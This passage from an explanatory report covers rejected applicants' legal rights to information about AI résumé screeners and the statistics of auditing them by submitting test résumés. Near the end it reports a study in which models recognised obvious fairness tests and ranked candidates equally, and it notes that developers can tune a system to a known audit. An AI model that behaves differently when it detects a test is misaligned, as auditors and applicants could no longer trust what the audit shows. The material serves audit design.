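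Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance in 2024 that supported treating some algorithmic scores for employers as consumer reports, but withdrew it in 2025. The case is now in federal court, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

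Whether the law applies to a screener may depend largely on where its data come from. A company that gathers information about people from across the internet and sells assessments of them resembles a background-check agency, while a screener that reads only the résumé an applicant submitted looks more like the software Eightfold describes. Even if the plaintiffs win, the law may still not apply to many language-model screeners.

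The right to dispute errors would help the payroll clerk if a parser had dropped one of her jobs, because she could see the mistake and have it corrected. She would not learn how many points she lost for her employment gap, and she could not dispute the weight the model gave to accurate information.

### Access and explanation in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an applicant in the EU can, without suing, ask an employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The employer normally has one month to answer. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a screener's score and a recruiter's notes should count as the applicant's personal data.

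The GDPR gives applicants further rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", demand that a person intervene, and contest the result. An employer could try to avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve every rejection.

The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 makes it harder for a company that scores people to argue that only its client makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score, and a lender had refused a loan after seeing it. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

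The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score determines which applications a recruiter opens. The argument is weaker if the recruiter reads every application and often overrules the score. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a résumé screener yet.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough.

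Of the laws in this section, this one comes closest to revealing decision criteria. The payroll clerk might be told, for example, that without the employment gap her score would have been 74 instead of 68, and that the cut-off was 70. A conventional credit model can produce this explanation by recalculating a formula. With a language model, the employer or vendor would have to test edited versions of her résumé, because the reasons the model gives may not reflect what determined the score.

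A company can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The applicant may receive less information than the regulator.

An EU applicant has fewer rights to information about other applicants than about herself. She can learn a good deal about her own score but may struggle to find out whether men with similar résumés scored higher. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected software developer who suspected discrimination wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else and on what basis. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence when a national court decides whether to presume discrimination.

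The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, with narrow exceptions. Vendors of these systems will have to document how they work, check training data for possible bias and design the systems to keep logs. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system and keep its logs for at least six months. Regulators can demand the technical documents, but applicants cannot.

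The Act also includes a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would still apply if a recruiter was involved. Lawmakers moved the start date for the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation covers only systems classed as high-risk, so applicants probably can't use it in practice until then.

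### California, Illinois and Colorado

California civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep applications and data from automated decision systems for four years. An applicant who sues can therefore expect relevant records to exist, though the regulations don't entitle her to see them before she sues. The regulations don't require bias tests, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how well, and what it did about the results.

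California's privacy law lets applicants ask for their personal information if the employer is a business large enough for the law to cover. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that personal information includes inferences a company has drawn about a person, which seems to cover a screening score. The company does not have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

From January 1, 2027, privacy regulations will require covered employers to notify applicants before using automated technology to make significant decisions, including hiring decisions. Applicants will be able to ask about the logic of the system, how the employer used its output and what the outcome was. But the rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can fall outside them if its recruiters understand the output, review other relevant information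 and have the authority to change the decision.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The same statute bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. It does not require them to test for bias or explain individual rejections. A separate Illinois law requires employers to explain how AI works before they use it to analyse a video interview, but it doesn't apply to résumés.

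Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers to assess the risk of discrimination and explain adverse decisions. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but keeps notice and record-keeping duties. After an adverse decision, employers must explain the technology's role and give applicants ways to correct wrong data and ask for human review. An applicant could still learn that a score influenced the decision without learning which part of her résumé lowered the score.

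### The federal retreat from adverse impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before anyone files a lawsuit. This could be the best way to obtain the résumés, scores and outcomes of all applicants for a job. Since 2025, the agency has largely stopped using this power to investigate adverse impact.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing adverse-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). The Commission gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested only on adverse impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed adverse-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

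According to the order, adverse-impact liability treats any difference between groups as near-proof of discrimination and so pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a related objection in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that the doctrine might one day conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court has not resolved that question.

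Defenders of the adverse impact doctrine reply that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can show that its practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, so an executive order cannot abolish it. Applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have done.

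The doctrine matters especially for screeners because often nobody has chosen the criteria that cause a disparity, so there may be no intent to prove. The objection that employers might respond by favouring some groups is also partly valid here, since many recent models have slightly favoured women or Black applicants in name tests.

Federal agencies can still act on disparate treatment. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the Commission's allegation that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. According to the Commission, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. Her two applications served as a paired-résumé test and pointed to age as the exact criterion. Such a test works best on a fixed rule, because a model's score could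 change between applications for other reasons.

### The UK regulator's audits

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has examined recruitment tools without waiting for complaints. It audited consenting companies that develop or supply AI for finding, screening and selecting candidates. Each company received its own audit report, and a public summary in November 2024 combined the findings without naming the companies.

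The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names or applications. Suppliers sometimes did this to monitor bias, but the regulator considered the results too inaccurate for that purpose. Some tools also collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, often without people's knowledge.

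The auditors made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. They asked suppliers to test for bias, collect less data and explain their tools more clearly. An auditor who can see a tool's settings and documents may find a filter for a protected characteristic. Name tests would miss that filter if the employer being tested had not switched it on. But the audits mainly assessed compliance with data protection law, and the published summary does not estimate how much an employment gap or a degree changes a score.

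After looking at suppliers, the regulator looked at employers, and in 2026 it reported that some were making solely automated decisions without realising it. These employers might wrongly tell applicants that a person had made the decision, and the applicants would then not know to ask for a human review.

### What one rejected applicant can get today

Suppose the payroll clerk applied to a large employer in New York City and suspects that a model rejected her. If Local Law 144 covers the tool, she can get a notice, group averages and a description of the tool's data, but not her score. If she files a discrimination claim, her lawyer could eventually seek the records in discovery. But after almost four years of litigation, *Mobley* has not produced a public account of what lowers a score.

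In California, an applicant can send the employer a privacy request now and ask specifically for the text it extracted from her résumé and any score or label. The company has 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45. It may refuse to treat the score as her personal information, or claim an exemption. If it discloses the score, she still won't learn what produced it. After January 1, she can also ask about the system's logic if the system substantially replaced a human decision.

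In the EU, an applicant should ask for the extracted text, the score, any recruiter's notes and the source of any other data. She should also ask whether the decision was automated and what change to her application would have altered the result. If the reply is incomplete, she can complain to the data protection authority for free. The employer is most likely to dispute the request for an explanation, arguing that a recruiter made the decision.

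In all three places, an applicant should ask soon and keep the job advert, her résumé and every email. European employers often delete rejected applications within months, and a vendor may replace the model even sooner.

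## What inputs and outputs alone can prove about decision criteria

Applicants and courts rarely get a document showing how a screener weighs a résumé, so an auditor usually has to infer the decision criteria by submitting résumés and recording the results. A well-designed test can prove that one feature changed the output, but proving that the screener follows a particular rule, or never makes a particular mistake, is much harder.

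### What a paired test measures

Suppose an auditor submits n résumés with a six-month employment gap, and then submits the same résumés without it. If Yᵢ(1) is the score of résumé i with the gap and Yᵢ(0) is its score without, the test measures

average effect of the gap = sum of [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] over all the résumés ÷ n

If résumés score an average of 6 points lower with the gap than without it, and reruns vary much less than that, the gap lowered these scores, because nothing else changed. The auditor can conclude this without knowing how the model works. The average difference would be the same if the gap lowered half the applicants' scores by 12 points and didn't affect the rest, but the auditor could see that pattern in the individual scores.

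The result holds for the résumés, prompt and model version she tested. Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. When they reworded the prompts in their own study, Black names at first appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But their sample had put Black names on weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when they compared names on the same applications.

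### Two rules that fit the same results

Suppose that every test résumé with an employment gap also lacks a degree, and every résumé without a gap has one. The screener rejects all the résumés with gaps and advances the others. It could be rejecting people for the gap or for the missing degree, and 100,000 more résumés like these would not tell the auditor which. She needs résumés that have one feature without the other:

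| Résumé | If the screener rejects gaps | If the screener rejects missing degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | Advances | Advances |
| No degree, gap | Rejects | Rejects |
| Degree, gap | Rejects | Advances |
| No degree, no gap | Advances | Rejects |

The last two rows distinguish between the rules and could also reveal one she had not considered. If the screener rejects both résumés, either feature is enough for rejection. If it advances both, it rejects only applicants who have a gap and no degree.

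Records of real applicants may contain few of these cases, because people who left university early may also have more gaps. An auditor who can edit résumés can create as many as she needs. But an edit may change more than she intended, since deleting a degree also removes the university's name and shortens the résumé.

### A million profiles

Testing every combination of features soon requires too many tests. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different profiles. A rule can advance or reject each profile, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. An auditor who has tested 10,000 profiles knows the decision for less than 1% of the total, and without further assumptions, the model could advance or reject any of the rest.

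Running a million tests is possible, since Gao and colleagues collected 1.9 million decisions. But thirty attributes, even with only two values each, give more than a billion profiles, and a real résumé has far more than thirty features that a model could respond to.

Auditors therefore assume that the rule is fairly simple. If each of the 20 attributes adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, every score depends on just 21 numbers, the 20 weights and a starting value. Letting each pair of attributes interact adds another 190. A few hundred well-chosen résumés can be enough to estimate all of these, which is why experiments on attribute weights can use so few.

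The estimates can't reveal an exception that the assumption rules out. Suppose a screener follows the simple formula except that it rejects everyone with one particular combination of ten attributes, which occurs in one profile in 1,024. An auditor who tests 3,000 random profiles has about a 5% chance of never testing one with that combination.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

The same arithmetic applies to any rare failure. Suppose an auditor changes the name on 3,000 randomly chosen applications and the decision never changes. If names in fact change the decision for a share p of applications, the chance of seeing no failures is

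(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but a rate just under that would still affect nearly 1,000 of every million applicants. With n tests and no failures, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, so lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests.

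The auditor can't tell from the limit who those 1,000 people are. If 0.1% of applicants mention a particular disability, a screener could reject every one of them and still have a 5% chance of passing. To rule this out, the auditor has to test applications from that group separately. The calculation also assumes that she sampled from the applications the screener receives. If a language model wrote her test résumés, the limit applies only to résumés of that kind.

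A test that finds no average gap only limits how large such a gap could be. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to rankings of four candidates. They estimated the 0.50-position gap at 0.48, but the margin of error for the 0.10-position gap included zero. With additional data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty against Black names larger than 0.052 positions. Their tests on lending and medical triage could have missed penalties several times that size.

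*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* states that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. One reproducible failure proves that a problem exists, but a model that handles every tested résumé correctly could still fail on the next one.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Even a complete list of the features that change a score would not show which are unfair. Rewarding experience or rewarding men's names can make a screener score women lower on average, but only experience is relevant to the job.

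Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to divide a gap between groups according to how it arises. They sort the contents of a résumé into qualifications (education and years of experience) and proxies (name and home state). The method then asks how the average score would change if one set took the values typical of men while the other kept the values typical of women. These scores are invented:

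| | Women's names and states | Men's names and states |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 68 | 69 |
| Men's qualifications | 70 | 72 |

The total gap is 72 − 68 = 4 points. Changing the qualifications adds 2 points with women's names and 3 with men's, so the method takes the average:

effect through qualifications = ½ [(70 − 68) + (72 − 69)] = 2.5 points

effect through proxies = ½ [(69 − 68) + (72 − 70)] = 1.5 points

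A standard name test can't measure the first of these effects because it assigns names at random, so men and women have the same experience on average. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, which preserved the typical differences in education and experience. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 as plain text, as an image, or as an image with a synthetic photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected traits (sex and race) and four models per format gave 120 cases.

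| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect of the trait, in résumés without a photo | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The cases that cancel out are the best argument for the method, because an audit of average scores would have found nothing, but there are only six of them. Yu and colleagues counted an effect whenever its own 95% interval excluded zero. By that standard, about six of 120 tests would be positive by chance even if the effect didn't exist, so the three rarest patterns are weak evidence. The counts also don't show how large the effects were.

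The 49 direct effects are puzzling. In these résumés, a man and a woman of the same age with the same name, state, education and experience would get the same résumé apart from random details, so a model could respond to sex only through those traits. Yu and colleagues suggest that models infer the trait from clues such as names, but an effect that runs through the name should count as a proxy effect. The direct effects more likely result from merging variables with many values, probably including names, into broader categories. Any influence of the original variables that the categories failed to capture would look like a direct effect.

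The results for race also omit an important cue, the first name. The researchers made first names depend only on sex and age, so a Black applicant in their data is no more likely than a white one to be called Lakisha. Only surnames carry information about race, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan used first names to signal it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size. They also say that sorting features into qualifications and proxies is a choice that depends on the job and the country. They count education as a qualification, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* the employer lost because it could not show that the high school diploma it required was related to the job. An auditor who counted that diploma as a qualification would have classed unlawful adverse impact as legitimate.

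Gaebler and colleagues regard name tests as a conservative measure of adverse impact because they miss the effects of other signs of race or sex. That is often true, but a name test can also get the direction of the impact wrong. If a model adds one point for a Black name but subtracts three for features more common on Black applicants' résumés, the test shows an advantage even though Black applicants lose overall.

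### Qualifications that the employer cannot see

In 1993, the economists Heckman and Siegelman argued that a correspondence test can find discrimination where there is none, even if both groups have equal résumés and employers believe the groups are equally good on average.

Suppose an employer calls applicants whose total quality exceeds 10. A résumé shows part of that quality, and the rest is hidden. The hidden part averages zero in both groups, but it varies more in group A (a standard deviation of 2) than in group B (a standard deviation of 1). If hidden quality follows a bell curve, these are the chances that an applicant is good enough:

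| Quality shown on the résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | 84% | 98% |

Very high and very low hidden quality are both more common in group A than in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé passes only if her hidden quality is very high, and one with a strong résumé fails only if it is very low. A researcher who sent out weak résumés would therefore conclude that employers discriminate against B, and one who sent out strong résumés would conclude that they discriminate against A.

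Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), showed how to correct for this if the résumés vary in quality. The model is

chance of a callback for a white applicant = Φ(βx − c)

chance of a callback for a Black applicant = Φ((βx + γ − c) ÷ σ)

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, x is the quality shown on the résumé, β is the weight employers give it, and c is the threshold. γ is any penalty for being Black, and σ is the spread of hidden quality among Black applicants relative to white ones. If every résumé has the same x, a low callback rate for Black applicants could come from γ or σ. If x varies, its effect is β for white applicants and β ÷ σ for Black ones. Dividing the first effect by the second gives σ, and the researcher can then solve for γ.

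The correction assumes that employers give a qualification the same weight for both groups. Researchers can partly check this when résumés vary in several qualifications. If the assumption holds, the ratio of a qualification's estimated effect in one group to its estimated effect in the other should be the same for every qualification.

Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. The estimated racial gap in callbacks fell from 3.0 percentage points in a standard analysis to between 2.4 and 2.7, and remained statistically significant. Hidden quality seemed to vary more among Black applicants (σ was between 1.15 and 1.37), but the difference from 1 could be due to chance. A larger spread would have helped Black applicants if the résumés were fairly weak, so Neumark concludes that the original study probably understated the penalty itself. A larger spread would also explain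 why better credentials raised callbacks less for Black names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan had attributed to employers rewarding those credentials less.

The objection is easier to deal with for a language model. An auditor who can see scores does not have to work backwards from yes-or-no answers, and she can easily repeat the test with weak, average and strong résumés. If the gap changes direction between these levels, she should not report a single average. If changing only the name changes a decision, the name affected that decision, whatever the reason, but the gap may not be the same for applicants of a different quality.

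### Whether race can change on its own

Most tests treat race as something a researcher can switch while keeping the rest of the person the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the more basic objection that this reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. She argues that race is a social category shaped by centuries of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, and that it affects what the other facts about a person mean.

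In one of her examples, a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma to make them equally qualified. But in a city with segregated schools of unequal quality, an employer may read the diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school sends another unusual signal. No choice of school is neutral, so the researcher has to use social knowledge to decide which résumés count as equal.

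Kohler-Hausmann still calls such tests important and valuable. In her view, they provide evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with these credentials *ought* to be treated the same, not because the researcher has isolated race. She argues that an employer who rejected people with freckles would be acting arbitrarily, but without the history that makes racial discrimination a distinct wrong.

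The objection also applies to methods like PopResume's. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies them, has described the central question in an employment discrimination case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) cites Kohler-Hausmann's argument that this question rests on a conceptual error. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that methods that divide an effect into paths still begin by switching race from one value to another, though they do at least trace its influence through education and other attributes.

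Many researchers answer that they are measuring the effect of *perceived* race, which an experimenter can change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether that effect is the same as disparate treatment.

The objection mainly limits what an auditor of a screener can claim. When she replaces one name with another, she can measure any change in the score without relying on a theory of race. Calling that change "the effect of race" claims more than the test shows. She can report the effect of these names on these résumés, and then argue separately that the applicants deserved equal scores. She can also vary the school along with the name to find out whether the same diploma affects the score differently under different names.

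### The case for and against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* adds practical objections to the logical one. An auditor who sees only the final output can't study the parts of a system separately, so she may mistake a rule that filters applications before they reach the model for the model's own judgement. Her findings also depend on which inputs she chooses to test. And a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem.

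The paper argues that access to a model's internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent. If an auditor could show, for example, that the model's activations contained no information about an applicant's sex, she would have better reason to trust it on résumés she had not tested. But the paper acknowledges that analyzing large models thoroughly is still an open challenge, so inspecting the internals cannot yet provide the guarantees that queries lack.

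*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that queries let an auditor choose new inputs, whereas historical records show only the cases that happened to come up. A code review or a description of the training data may also miss how the finished system behaves.

Querying the whole résumé-screening system has another advantage over inspecting the model, because the results include the effects of the parser, the prompt and the cut-off. Black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor tested the system that employers use, under the conditions in which they use it, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far when it says that this is guaranteed.

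### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

A vendor might give an auditor a test account with a newer model, a different prompt or no parser. This may be unintentional, because test accounts can have different default settings. The auditor can ask for the model version, the full prompt, the settings, the parser and each employer's cut-off, but the answers show only what the vendor believes or says is running.

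Replaying past decisions is a stronger check. The auditor picks applications at random from an employer's records, submits the original files to the test system, and compares the new scores with the recorded ones. She should choose the applications herself, from a period before the vendor knew about the audit, so that nobody could have prepared for them.

Some decisions will differ even if the systems are identical, because a language model's answers can vary. Suppose the test system changes its decision on 6% of reruns. If 35 of 500 replayed decisions (7%) differ from the records, chance could easily explain the difference. If 100 (20%) differ, something has changed. For a system that always gives the same answer, 500 matches out of 500 would still allow a mismatch rate as high as about 0.6%.

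Replaying real applications does not show that the live system treats *edited* résumés the same way. For example, it might flag near-duplicates. The auditor could submit some of her paired résumés through the employer's ordinary application portal and ask the employer afterwards for the recorded scores. The employer would have to cooperate, but the people who run the screener would not need to know which applications are hers.

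The model itself may also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models their own earlier requests and asked what each request had been for. When four candidates had identical profiles and different names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, they did so only 2% of the time. (With a multiple-choice question, the models called 70% of these disguised comparisons fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of comparisons with no difference in race or sex, so those answers mean little.)

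In the obvious tests, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models recognised both kinds of comparison as tests, so the experiment can't show whether recognition caused the ties. An auditor can avoid this problem by submitting one candidate at a time or by mixing the paired résumés with ordinary ones.

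A match lasts only until someone changes the system. An auditor can keep a digital fingerprint of the prompt and settings files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the files in use. If the screener runs an open-weight model, she can do the same for the weights. If the vendor rents the model, neither the vendor nor the auditor can fingerprint it, so the auditor would have to resubmit a fixed set of résumés regularly and check whether the scores change.
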